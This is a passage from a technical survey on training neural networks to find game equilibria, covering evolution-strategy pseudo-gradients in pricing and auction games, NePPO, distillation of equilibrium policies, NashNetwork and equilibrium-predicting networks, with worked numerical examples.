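$$\underbrace{\frac{f(x+\sigma z)}{\sigma}\,z}_{\text{one-point}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{f(x+\sigma z) - f(x)}{\sigma}\,z}_{\text{forward}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{f(x+\sigma z) - f(x-\sigma z)}{2\sigma}\,z}_{\text{central}}$$

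All three have the same average. Subtracting $f(x)$ does not change it because $z$ averages to zero, and the central version preserves it because $-z$ is as likely as $z$.

Their noise is very different, as one step in the pricing game shows. Both sellers charge 2, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and seller 1 draws $z = 1$. It earns 20.58 at a price of 2.1 and 19.38 at 1.9, so the central estimate is $(20.58 - 19.38)/0.2 = 6$, which is the true slope. With a step size of 0.1, the seller moves its price from 2 to 2.6. The one-point estimate would be 205.8 for $z = 1$ and −193.8 for $z = -1$. These also average to 6, but each is far from 6 because it mostly reflects the profit of about 20 that the seller earns either way.

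When $z$ is drawn from a normal distribution, the one-point estimate has a standard deviation of about 200, so seller 1 would need about 110,000 draws to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the slope. The central estimate has a standard deviation of 8.5 and needs 200 draws for the same precision. The forward estimate is almost as accurate as the central estimate here and takes about half as many runs, because one measurement of $f(x)$ can be reused for every perturbation.

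With more weights, each draw gives less information about any one of them. If the payoff is roughly linear over the range of the perturbations, averaging $J$ central estimates leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{(d+1)/J}$ times the length of the gradient. For $d = 1{,}400$ weights and $J = 25$ draws, the error is about 7.5 times the length of the gradient. A single step therefore goes mostly in a random direction, and the search makes progress only because the errors of many small steps cancel.

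In a real market, a seller can charge only one price at a time, so it cannot measure both sides of a perturbation under the same conditions. In *Zeroth-Order Learning in Continuous Games via Residual Pseudogradient Estimates*, Huang and Hu (2023) instead subtract the previous round's payoff from the current one, which removes most of the constant part without extra measurements. They prove that in strongly monotone games, where the pull towards equilibrium grows at least in proportion to the distance from it, the error after $t$ rounds shrinks almost as fast as $1/t$. Earlier one-point methods had guarantees of $t^{-1/3}$ or $t^{-1/2}$. Reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many rounds at the slowest of these rates, but little more than 10 times as many with the residual method.

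### Why smoothing helps in auctions

Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder, the only rival bids 6, and the winner pays its own bid. The bidder earns nothing with a bid $b$ below 6 and $10 - b$ with a bid above it. The slope of this payoff is zero below 6 and −1 above it, so a method that follows the slope will either leave the bid unchanged or lower it, even though raising it from 5.9 to 6.1 would win the item at a profit of 3.9. Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that backpropagation, the usual way to compute a network's gradients, therefore drives every bidder in a simulated auction to bid zero.

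Random perturbations can detect the jump because they sometimes cross it. With $\sigma = 0.2$ applied directly to the bid, the smoothed payoff has a slope of about 6.7 at 5.9, which correctly pushes the bid up. But smoothing also moves the optimum from just above 6 to about 6.41, because a randomly perturbed bid needs a safety margin. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.02 lowers the peak to 6.06, but the slope at 5.9 is then practically zero, so a search that starts there gets no signal.

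In most auction models, the expected payoff changes smoothly with the bid, because a bidder does not know the rivals' bids and a slightly higher bid wins slightly more often. But a simulator returns the outcomes of individual auctions, which can jump when the bid changes slightly.

### Evolution strategies for both searches

Li and Wellman used evolution strategies for both levels of nested regret minimisation. Their auctions are symmetric, so all bidders can share one network, and the number of weights to search does not grow with the number of bidders. The inner search perturbs only the deviating bidder's copy of the network. The outer search perturbs the shared network and runs an inner search for each perturbed version.

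This search requires many simulated auctions. They set the number of random directions to $4 + 3\lfloor \log d \rfloor$, which is 25 for 1,400 weights, and tested a perturbation both ways along each direction. Each test averaged the results of 5,000 simulated auctions, so one inner step used 250,000. An outer step needs 50 inner searches, so it would use 1.25 billion auctions if each search ran for 100 steps.

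Li and Wellman first checked the method on auctions with known equilibria and uniformly distributed bidder values. With $N$ bidders, the equilibrium bid is $(N-1)/N$ of the bidder's value if the winner pays its own bid, the full value if the winner pays the second-highest bid, and $(N-1)/(N-2)$ times the value if it pays the third-highest. The networks learned these rules for two to four bidders, but failed to learn the equilibrium of all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids.

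The tests on the scheduling and identical-goods auctions went up to 15 bidders and 15 goods. Repeated best response did badly in nearly all of them. The nested search still outperformed the pool methods in the identical-goods auctions, but its lead was largest with five bidders.

Li and Wellman also compared the five-bidder results with a strong hand-written strategy, which predicts the prices and then computes the best bids for them. Its regret was 5.30 in the scheduling auction and 11.0 in the identical-goods auction, compared with 3.51 and 7.62 for the nested search. Yet a bidder who switched from the nested search's network to the hand-written strategy would have gained 3.46 and 3.05, respectively. In the scheduling auction, this hand-written deviation was therefore nearly as profitable as the best one in a large set of trained networks. But in the same auction, nobody could gain by switching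 from the repeated-best-response network to the hand-written strategy, although that network's regret against the full set was 19.1.

A good starting point reduces outer search. *Nash Equilibrium Individualized Treatment Regimes under Network Interference* (2026) describes a method for finding a rule that decides from a person's characteristics whether they should take a treatment, when one person's treatment also affects others. The method begins with repeated best responses, in which people take the treatment if its estimated benefit under the current rule is positive. Evolution strategies then minimise the estimated regret, starting from a low-regret rule from the first stage. This makes sense even if best responses cycle, provided that the first stage keeps the lowest-regret rule it finds.

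### Neural pseudogradient ascent

Bichler and colleagues dropped the inner search. In their method, neural pseudogradient ascent, every bidder follows the pseudo-gradient of its own payoff, which is simultaneous ascent with network weights as the variables. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of 131,072 auctions, with values for every bidder, and compute each bidder's average payoff under the current networks.
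2. For each bidder, make 64 randomly perturbed copies of its network and replay the same auctions with each copy, while the other bidders keep their current networks.
3. Subtract the payoff from step 1 from each copy's payoff, multiply the difference by the copy's perturbation, and average. This is the forward estimate.
4. Update all the networks together.

Replaying the same auctions matters because a lucky batch raises the payoffs of both the original network and its copies, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the luck. When all bidders share one network, an iteration simulates about 8.4 million auctions, which took less than a second on a consumer graphics card when a single item was for sale. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of ten units. Before the search began, Bichler and colleagues trained them to bid close to the bidders' true values, because a bidder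 who never wins gets no signal to learn from.

They also give a convergence theorem. It covers symmetric auctions with smooth expected payoffs, in which all bidders share a network and the step sizes shrink suitably. With probability 1, the method then converges to a local equilibrium in which no bidder can gain more than

$$\kappa = Z\,(\delta + 2L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma).$$

Here $Z$ bounds how fast the expected payoff changes with the bid, $\delta$ is the error with which the network can represent an arbitrary bidding rule, and $L$ depends on the network's design. Smoothing the game adds the term with $\sigma$. "Local" means the bound covers only small changes of strategy, so a bidder might still gain more from a large one.

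The theorem applies only to a restricted game in which all bidders have to change strategy together, and an equilibrium of that game need not be an equilibrium of the auction. Its proof relies on a potential function, which Bichler and colleagues define as the payoff each bidder earns when all of them use the same network. In the pricing game, the corresponding function is $x(12 - x)$, which peaks at the collusive price of 6. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, if all bidders halve their bids, the same bidder wins and pays half as much, so the function keeps rising as bids approach zero.

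The algorithm perturbs one bidder's network at a time instead of climbing this function. In the pricing game, it would follow the slope $12 - 3x$ to the true equilibrium at 4. The proof therefore does not explain why the method works, and only the experiments support it.

The learned strategies performed well. In single-item auctions with uniformly distributed values, a bidder who used the learned strategy against rivals at the known equilibrium lost 0.01% of the equilibrium payoff with two bidders and 0.84% with ten. With ten bidders and normally distributed values, the loss was 3.1%. In auctions where two bidders each want one item and a third wants both, the estimated gain from deviating was between 0.7% and 1.3% of the best available payoff. Runs from different starting points all ended at the same equilibrium, which suggests that the solutions were more than locally stable.

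Results were worse with several identical units. For four bidders and four units, with winners paying their own bids, the estimated loss is below 1% in the main text but 7.2% in the supplement's detailed results. In another four-unit auction, bidding one's true value for every unit is an equilibrium, yet the networks did not learn to bid properly for the fourth unit. No bidder ever won all four during training, so the fourth bid never affected a payoff and its pseudo-gradient was zero.

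### Perturbing every player at once

If the players need separate networks, the standard method perturbs one network at a time, so a game with 20 players needs 20 sets of simulator runs per step. *Joint-Perturbation Simultaneous Pseudo-Gradient* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) perturbs all the networks together and uses the same runs for every player.

To see why this works, let $x$ contain the weights of all the players, and apply the pseudo-gradient formula to player $i$'s payoff as a function of the whole vector:

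$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(x + \sigma z)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(x+\sigma z)\, z\big].$$

The result says how player $i$'s payoff responds to every player's weights. For simultaneous ascent, player $i$ needs only the part that concerns its own weights, so we keep the corresponding part $z_i$ of the perturbation:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, u_i(x + \sigma z)\, z_i.$$

One simulator evaluation returns every player's payoff and therefore gives an estimate for every player. The central version needs two evaluations.

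In the pricing game at (2, 2), suppose both sellers draw $z = 1$. Seller 1 earns 20.79 at (2.1, 2.1) and 19.19 at (1.9, 1.9), so the estimate is 8. If seller 2 draws $z = -1$ instead, seller 1 earns 20.37 at (2.1, 1.9) and 19.57 at (1.9, 2.1), and the estimate is 4. The average is again 6. Perturbing both prices together saves runs but makes each estimate noisier, because the rival's price change adds 2 to the estimate or subtracts 2 from it. This extra noise grows with the number of players whose policies affect a given player's payoff.

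The two methods also smooth the game differently. Perturbing one player at a time averages over that player's perturbations, while joint perturbation averages over all players' perturbations. The difference vanishes as $\sigma$ shrinks.

Huang and Hu report that Bravo and colleagues had already studied players who all perturb their actions at the same time and each learn from their own single payoff. Martin and Sandholm's contribution is to use this principle as a computational shortcut for training networks centrally, and to show that it is effective there.

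They tested the method on games in which each evaluation takes a lot of computation. In one auction, 20 bidders compete for 20 different items and each can use only one, so computing the outcome means solving an assignment problem. In another, bidders compete for limited space and the auctioneer must solve an integer program. The other two games were a sequence of ten auctions and a bidding game with budgets, also with 20 players. Each player's network had one hidden layer of 64 units.

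After the same number of iterations, joint and one-at-a-time perturbation had similar exploitability, so the extra noise did little harm. Joint perturbation reached that level in far less time, even though Martin and Sandholm ran the older method's evaluations in parallel on the graphics card. They also ran auctions with 10 players, and the advantage grew with the number of players. They estimated exploitability by training each player's deviation with another evolution strategy for 1,024 iterations. This is adequate for comparing two methods, but it would miss deviations that are hard for evolution strategies to reach.

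Joint perturbation doesn't help in symmetric games like those of Li and Wellman, where perturbing one bidder already gives the update for the network that all bidders share. Martin and Sandholm's method doesn't require symmetry, and the players' networks can differ in size.

Very large networks are hard to perturb because every copy needs its own random number for every weight. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, perturb each $m \times n$ weight matrix by $AB^{\top}/\sqrt{r}$, where $A$ has size $m \times r$, $B$ has size $n \times r$, and $r$ is small. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 with $r = 1$, this takes 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) explains that the program regenerates these numbers from a random seed instead of storing them. Sarkar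 and colleagues report a hundredfold increase in training speed for models with a billion weights. The speed-up comes from running the networks faster, so it helps little if the simulator takes most of the time.

### NePPO

Another way to avoid searching thousands of weights directly is to perturb something smaller that determines them. *NePPO* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) perturbs the parameters of a shared objective $\Phi$, a function of the policy profile. If all players try to maximise $\Phi$, they face a cooperative game, for which learning algorithms are much more reliable. The outer search adjusts the parameters until the solution of this game is also close to an equilibrium of the original one. If $\Phi$ were an exact potential function, the solution would be exactly an equilibrium, hence the name near-potential policy optimisation.

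Let $\pi^\Phi$ be a profile in which no player can raise $\Phi$ by changing its own policy, and let $b_i$ be player $i$'s best response to the others' policies in $\pi^\Phi$, measured by its real payoff. The score for player $i$ is

$$F_i(\Phi) = \rho_i(\pi^\Phi) + \Big[\Phi(\pi^\Phi) - \Phi(b_i, \pi^\Phi_{-i})\Big].$$

The first term is player $i$'s regret. The second is the amount of $\Phi$ lost when player $i$ deviates to its best response, which cannot be negative by the definition of $\pi^\Phi$. Regret is therefore at most $F_i$, so $\pi^\Phi$ is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium if no player's $F_i$ exceeds $\epsilon$, as the theorem states.

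One of the paper's examples has two players with two actions each:

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| $A_2$ | 0.5, 1.75 | 0, 2 |

The equilibrium is $(A_1, B_1)$. Let $\Phi$ be a weighted average of the two payoffs, with weight $w$ on player 1's. At $w = 0.5$, $\Phi$ is highest at $(A_2, B_1)$. Player 1 could gain 0.5 there by switching to $A_1$, which would lower $\Phi$ from 1.125 to 1, so $F_1 = 0.625$. When $w$ is above 0.6, $\Phi$ is highest at $(A_1, B_1)$ and both scores drop to zero. In the published run, the search settled at $w \approx 0.75$.

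The full algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction $u$ of length 1 in the space of $\Phi$'s $p$ parameters, and form $w + \delta u$ and $w - \delta u$.
2. For both versions, update the players' policies with a cooperative learning algorithm so that they increase $\Phi$, starting from the current policies.
3. For both versions, update each player's best response with ordinary reinforcement learning while the others stay fixed.
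4. Simulate play to estimate every $F_i$, and combine the estimates into the smooth maximum $\tilde F = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_i e^{\beta F_i}$.
5. Move the parameters by a central estimate: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{p}{2\delta}\big(\tilde F(w+\delta u) - \tilde F(w-\delta u)\big)\,u$.

The smooth maximum exceeds the largest score by at most $\log n/\beta$, where $n$ is the number of players. For six players and $\beta = 10$, this bound is 0.18.

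The theorem assumes that steps 2 and 3 find exact solutions. If player $i$'s deviation could still raise $\Phi$ by up to $a$, and the estimated best response earns $c$ less than the true one, the same algebra bounds the regret by $F_i + a + c$. Reinforcement learning gives no upper limit on either error, so a low score alone does not guarantee low regret. The published training curves show both errors, with "best responses" that earned less than the policy they were supposed to beat.

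Kalanther and colleagues also do not prove that the loop converges, leaving this to future work. The theorem does not guarantee that the chosen family of functions contains a $\Phi$ with a low score.

The second term of the score also depends on the scale of $\Phi$. Dividing $\Phi$ by 100 leaves its maximisers unchanged but makes the term 100 times smaller, so its size is meaningful only if the family of functions fixes that scale. The term can also be far larger than the regret near a mixed equilibrium. One example is matching pennies with $\Phi = -(x-p)^2 - (y-q)^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the players' probabilities of heads, $p = 0.51$ and $q = 0.5$. At the profile $(p, q)$, player 2's best response is to always play tails, which gains 0.01 but lowers $\Phi$ by 0.25. The theorem therefore guarantees an epsilon of 0.26 for a profile whose regret is 0.01.

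Kalanther and colleagues used this quadratic family to compare NePPO with two standard methods, IPPO and MAPPO, on a series of two-by-two games. In IPPO, each player improves its own payoff by reinforcement learning. MAPPO, as they used it, maximises the sum of the payoffs. Setting 0 is the game above, and setting 1 is a version of matching pennies. The table shows the largest regret.

| Setting | MAPPO | IPPO | NePPO |
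|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.4 | 1.100 | did not converge | 0.036 |
| 0.6 | 1.400 | did not converge | 0.052 |
| 0.8 | 1.700 | did not converge | 0.034 |
| 1 | not reported | 0.011 | 0.000 |

IPPO failed in the three games between 0.4 and 0.8, whose only equilibria are mixed, because the players' policies cycled. Setting 1 also has only a mixed equilibrium, but it is the equal mix, which an untrained network already roughly plays. IPPO's low regret there may therefore come more from its starting point than from learning.

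NePPO's regrets are at most about 4% of the payoff range. But the quadratic $\Phi$ peaks at $(p, q)$, so choosing its parameters amounts to choosing the two players' probabilities. These results therefore show that minimising regret over two numbers works well, but they provide little evidence about learned potential functions.

Simple World Comm is a harder test, a simulated world with six agents in which some collect food while adversaries hunt them. Most agents see only part of the world, and a lead adversary can send messages to its team. Here $\Phi$ was the discounted sum of a weighted average of the agents' rewards, with weights that a one-layer network computes from the current state. The largest regret was 11.14 for NePPO, 23.90 for IPPO and 51.78 for MAPPO.

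NePPO clearly did best, but Kalanther and colleagues do not give the range of payoffs, so it is hard to judge whether 11.14 is small. They report one figure per method with no measure of spread, and they found the deviations by reinforcement learning, so the true regrets may be higher. During training, each outer step included only one update of each inner solver, far short of the exact solutions in the theorem, and regret rose before it began to fall.

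### Choosing the perturbation size, batch and step

The perturbation size $\sigma$ is usually the hardest parameter to choose. If each simulated profit has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise gives a central estimate of the slope in the pricing game an error of about $0.7/\sigma$. This error is 7 at $\sigma = 0.1$, slightly more than the slope of 6 at (2, 2), and 71 at $\sigma = 0.01$. A larger $\sigma$ reduces the error without adding bias in this game, because profit is a quadratic function of price and central estimates are unbiased for quadratics. But in the auction example, a larger $\sigma$ moved the best bid away from its true value.

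Jumps in the payoff make a small $\sigma$ worse even without simulator noise. Martin and Sandholm prove that if a payoff changes at no more than a fixed rate, the typical size of the central estimate has an upper limit that does not depend on $\sigma$. If payoffs are known only to stay within a range $C$, the limit is $C\sqrt{d}/(2\sigma)$, which doubles when $\sigma$ halves.

Values of $\sigma$ do not transfer well between networks. Martin and Sandholm used 0.1. Bichler and colleagues used $1/d$, or about 0.007 for a network with one input and one output. Li and Wellman tuned it separately for each function they optimised. The effect of a perturbation on actions is more informative than its effect on weights. If a typical perturbation changes a seller's price by a hundredth of a cent, the simulator's output will hardly change. If it moves the price across half the permitted range, the estimate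 will provide little information about the current policy.

A batch with a fixed number of simulator runs can use more perturbations or more runs per perturbation. More perturbations help if most of the error comes from the random directions, as it does with many weights and little simulator noise. More runs per perturbation help if repeated measurements of the same perturbation disagree. Reusing the same random events for all perturbations, as Bichler and colleagues do, reduces the error from simulator noise without extra runs.

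The step size then determines how much of the remaining error ends up in the policy. Suppose that both sellers share one price, start at 2, and use a single central estimate per step, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and a profit noise of 1:

| Step size | Steps to remove 99% of the initial error | Typical distance from 4 afterwards | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
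| 0.001 | 1,530 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

With a fixed step size, the price keeps fluctuating around 4. Starting with large steps and shrinking them later gives fast early progress and a small final error. Averaging 100 estimates per step reduces the fluctuation about as much as making the steps 100 times smaller, without slowing the approach to 4.

The players' payoffs are a poor guide to whether these settings are right, since payoffs can rise while the profile moves away from equilibrium. Some direct checks work better:

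- **Perturbation too small:** two independent estimates at the same weights point in unrelated directions, and a larger $\sigma$ makes them agree. In auctions, many perturbations leave every payoff unchanged.
- **Perturbation too large:** the perturbed networks earn much less on average than the unperturbed one, or regret stops falling and drops again when $\sigma$ is halved.
- **Batch too small:** runs that differ only in their random numbers end with very different regrets, and a larger batch brings them together.
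- **Step too large:** regret levels off and falls soon after the step size is cut. If a smaller step only slows the policies' movement around a loop, the game itself is making them cycle, and the search needs a different update rule.

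## Storing equilibrium policies in neural networks

An evolution strategy that searches over network weights produces a network that a player can use directly. Other searches may produce, for example, a separate list of action probabilities for every state they visited, or a mix of dozens of policies. Storing such a result in one network requires a further training step called distillation, which Liu's pricing system relies on. Distillation is much faster than a search over weights because the training targets are already known, but the distilled network can have higher regret than the original.

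### Why a table fails

Suppose five sellers each see all five prices from the previous period. With 10 price levels there are 100,000 states, and a table of one seller's action probabilities has a million entries. If each seller also sees all five stock levels, with 20 possible levels each, the number of states rises to $3.2 \times 10^{11}$, and no search could visit them all. A network that takes these ten numbers as inputs and has two hidden layers of 64 units and ten outputs has 5,514 weights.

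Besides its size, a table has the drawback that it prevents a strategy from generalising from one state to another, as Pérolat, Strub and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data*. If the search found a good price for when the rivals charged 3.9 and 4.1, a table still has no entry for 3.9 and 4.2, whereas a network gives a price close to the one for the neighbouring state. This helps where the equilibrium changes smoothly with the state but does harm where it jumps.

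### The distillation procedure

Distillation has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of states and policies. Play the game with the policies from the search, and record each state $s$ with the probabilities $\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)$ that the search found for it. Some states should come from play in which one player deviates, because the other players' actions there determine whether the deviation pays.
2. Choose a loss, which measures how far the network's probabilities $\hat\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)$ are from the targets.
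3. Adjust the weights to reduce the average loss, and stop when the loss on a separate set of states no longer falls. The loss has a known formula, so ordinary backpropagation can replace pseudo-gradients.
4. Search again for profitable deviations, this time against the networks. The regret of the original policies does not carry over.

The two usual losses are squared error and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

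$$\sum_{a} \big(\hat\pi_i(a \mid s) - \pi_i(a \mid s)\big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid s)\, \ln\frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_i(a \mid s)}.$$

Squared error and KL divergence differ mainly in how they treat rare actions. Suppose the target policy plays a surprise price cut 2% of the time, while one network plays it 0.01% of the time and another 3.99%. Both networks have the same squared error, about 0.0008, but the KL divergence is 0.086 for the first and 0.006 for the second. KL divergence is therefore the safer choice when an action has to remain possible, for example because its threat deters the other players.

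### How much regret copying can add

A convenient measure of copying error is the total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player's network is within a distance $\eta$ of its target policy, replacing one player's policy with its copy changes any player's expected payoff by at most $\eta$.

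In a one-shot game with $n$ players, replace the policies one at a time. Player $i$'s current payoff depends on all $n$ policies, so it falls by at most $n\eta$. The payoff of its best deviation depends only on the other $n-1$ policies, so it rises by at most $(n-1)\eta$. Regret is the difference between the two, which gives

$$\rho_i(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \rho_i(\pi) + (2n-1)\,\eta.$$

With three players, $\eta = 0.02$ and an original epsilon of 0.01, the networks are guaranteed an epsilon of at most 0.11. Copying the policies into networks accounts for 0.10 of that, so a longer search would hardly improve the guarantee. A general lemma in *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives an increase of up to $4n\eta$, or 0.24 here. It is looser because it does not use the fact that a player's own policy has no effect on the value of its best deviation.

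The training loss bounds $\eta$. By Pinsker's inequality, $\eta$ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a KL divergence of 0.0008 guarantees $\eta \le 0.02$. With squared error and 10 actions, the loss must be below 0.00016 for the same guarantee. In a game with many states, these bounds must hold in each state, but the training loss is only an average over states.

In a Markov game the error compounds. Imagine the original policies and their copies playing side by side with the same random numbers. In each step there is a chance of up to $n\eta$ that some copy picks a different action. After that the two games may be in different states, and every later reward may differ by 1. A first difference at step $t$ therefore changes the total by at most $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. Adding this up over all steps, for the current payoff and for the best deviation, gives

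$$\rho_i(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \rho_i(\pi) + \frac{(2n-1)\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same three players, the formula allows an increase of up to 10, which is the entire range of total payoffs. Because only one difference can come first, this limit can be lowered to 6.8, but that is still too large to be useful. Keeping the increase within 1% of the range using the formula requires $\eta \le 0.0002$, or at most one wrong action in 5,000.

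These are worst cases, and they overstate regret particularly badly for prices. If a network charges 3.9 instead of 4, the total-variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the two policies never choose the same price. Yet when both sellers in the pricing game make this error, each has a regret of only 0.011. For continuous actions, the size of the error in the action is a better guide to regret, provided that payoffs vary continuously with the actions.

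The network can also play worse than its training loss suggests, because a small mistake may lead to a state that is missing from the training data, where its next mistake is larger. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called dataset aggregation, which lets the network play, records the states it reaches, obtains the correct policy for them, adds these states and policies to the data and trains the network again. In a game, the added states should also include those that the best known deviations lead to. The remedy works only if the search can start from any state.

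### When the targets come from different equilibria

A game may have several equilibria, and a network that accurately learns their average may not store an equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each earns 1 if both choose A, 0.1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. There are two equilibria, one where both choose A and one where both choose B. Now suppose that half of the training pairs for this state come from a search that ended at the first equilibrium, and half from a search that ended at the second.

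If the network gives A a probability $p$, its average squared error for that action is $\tfrac12(1-p)^2 + \tfrac12 p^2$, which is smallest at $p = 0.5$. KL divergence is also smallest there. Both players therefore play A half the time, and each earns an average of $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.275$. Always playing A against such an opponent earns an average of 0.5, so each player has a regret of 0.225, although every training target had a regret of zero.

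More data or a larger network will not help, because the network has already reached the lowest possible loss. A training loss that levels off well above zero is the warning sign. A similar problem can arise gradually across states. If the search ends at A in some states and at B in similar ones, a smooth network blends the two in between.

The simplest remedy is to keep the pairs from a single run and start the search in each new state from the solution in a neighbouring state. Another is to apply a fixed rule, such as keeping the equilibrium with the highest total payoff among those found. A third is to give the network the run number as an extra input. All players must then receive the same number, because if they draw it separately, they will again mismatch half the time.

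Training can also continue on the game itself, but the result depends on the objective. When both players choose A with probability $p$, and $p$ is above 1/11, each has a regret of $(1-p)(1.1p - 0.1)$, which is largest at $p \approx 0.55$. A method that reduces regret by small steps from $p = 0.5$ therefore lowers $p$ until it reaches 1/11, a third equilibrium in which each player earns only 0.09. Simultaneous ascent from the same point ends with both players at A, because at $p = 0.5$ each player earns more by choosing A more often.

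### Averaging on purpose

Some methods need an average of past policies. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy in fictitious play converges to an equilibrium even when the latest policy keeps cycling. Storing hundreds of old policies is inconvenient, so Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play (2016) gives each player two networks. One learns a best response to the opponents by reinforcement learning. The other learns by distillation to imitate all the first network's past best responses, using a random sample of past actions that weights early and late rounds equally.

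Deep CFR, which Brown, Lerer and colleagues introduced in 2019, does the same for counterfactual regret minimisation, the classic algorithm for poker. In every round, that algorithm estimates how much more each action would have earned and plays actions in proportion to their accumulated positive gains. Deep CFR trains networks to predict these gains. After the last round, it trains a final network on the policies from all rounds, using squared error and weighting later rounds more heavily. Steinberger's Single Deep CFR, from the same year, drops the final network. It keeps the gain-predicting networks from every round and draws one at the start of each game. It reached lower exploitability in poker because it avoids the final network's approximation error.

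To average policies in a sequential game, each policy's action probabilities in a state must be weighted by how often that policy makes the choices that lead there. Suppose a player mixes two policies equally. The first makes the choices that lead to state $s$ 90% of the time and then raises, while the second makes them 10% of the time and then folds. A player who has reached $s$ is probably using the first policy, so the mix raises there 90% of the time, rather than the 50% a plain average would give. Sampling actions from actual play produces these weights automatically.

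The output of policy-space response oracles (PSRO) can be compressed in the same way, by repeatedly drawing a policy from the mix, playing a whole episode with it and recording its actions. The network needs the player's own past actions as an input to keep to one policy throughout an episode. Without them, it may turn an equal mix of "always cut the price" and "never cut it" into cutting half the time at every step. Its average payoff against a fixed opponent still matches the mix's, but an opponent that reacts to the sequence of actions may do better or worse than against the mix. Neural population learning (2022) avoids the problem by keeping the whole pool of policies in one network, with an extra input that selects the policy.

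### NashNetwork

Distillation requires a finished search to copy, but Pérolat and colleagues trained networks on a fixed record of past play, with each entry containing a state, the players' actions, their rewards and the next state. Their NashNetwork gives every player one network for its policy and another for its Q-function. Both are necessary because values alone do not determine a stationary equilibrium in a general Markov game, as Zinkevich and colleagues showed in 2006.

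The training objective uses two conditions on the estimated value $v_i$ of each state:

$$v_i(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[r_i(s,a) + \gamma\, v_i(s')\big], \qquad v_i(s) = \max_{a_i}\, \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[r_i(s,a) + \gamma\, v_i(s')\big].$$

The first condition holds when $v_i$ is the value of the current policies, and the second holds when $v_i$ is the value of player $i$'s best response. If both hold for every player, no player can gain by deviating. Training reduces the violations of both conditions, called Bellman residuals, so it doesn't need an inner search for deviations.

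Small residuals guarantee a small average gain from deviating. If $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the mean squared residuals for the two conditions, the root-mean-square gain over players and states is at most $\sqrt{2C\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$, where $C \ge 1$ is larger when the policies lead to states that are rare in the data. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is at least $14\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The average can be small even if a player can gain a lot in a few states. For example, if a player can gain 10 in one state out of 100 and nothing in the others, the root-mean-square gain is only 1.

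The tests used random games with 100 states, five actions, and one, two or five players. After training on 2,500 recorded moves, the players could increase their total reward by at most 8% on average. Only one player moved in each state, so a table of all the policies would have needed 500 numbers, which is fewer than the number of weights in a single network. The experiment therefore shows that the objective works, but it doesn't show that the networks can replace a table too large to store.

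The games were also deterministic, which avoids a bias that random transitions introduce into training. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 10. Even if every estimated value is right, the value of the recorded next state differs from the average by 5, which adds $0.9^2 \times 25 \approx 20$ to the squared residual. Training can reduce this term by making the estimated values of the two states more similar than they should be. Pérolat and colleagues found the results for random transitions less conclusive. More recent methods for general Markov games, such as NePPO, train best responses by reinforcement learning instead.

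### Networks that predict equilibria

Some algorithms have to solve a new small game at every step, as PSRO does with its payoff table. A network can learn to take a payoff table as input and return an equilibrium directly. Training it to copy an ordinary solver's answers is a poor method, because the solver may return different equilibria for similar games.

Even when a game has only one equilibrium, a small change in payoffs can make it jump. In an example from Duan and colleagues, player 2 always prefers action U, and player 1 then earns 0.5 from L and $0.5 - \epsilon$ from R. Raising the payoff from R by $2\epsilon$ moves the equilibrium from L to R, however small $\epsilon$ is. A smooth network cannot reproduce this jump, but its output can still have low regret because both actions have almost no regret near the switch. Duan and colleagues therefore trained their network to minimise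 the largest regret. They computed regret directly from the payoff table, so they needed no solved examples.

They also proved that this kind of learning is possible in principle. With enough training games from a fixed distribution, the trained network's average regret comes within any chosen margin of the best that networks of its type can achieve. The theorem does not establish how low that best regret is. It also requires far more data than they used. For two players with 300 actions each and a margin of 0.1, its formula gives more than a billion games, even for very smooth networks and with constants ignored.

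In practice, fewer than 18,000 training games were enough. On new games from five families, including price competition and majority voting, average regret was between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for random strategies. The network solved the test set in under half a second, while conventional algorithms took one second to three minutes to reach the same regret, and some runs never reached it. But Duan and colleagues trained a separate network for each family, and some families may be easy to learn. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, the standard equilibrium is for both players to claim the lowest amount, so one fixed answer could suit many games.

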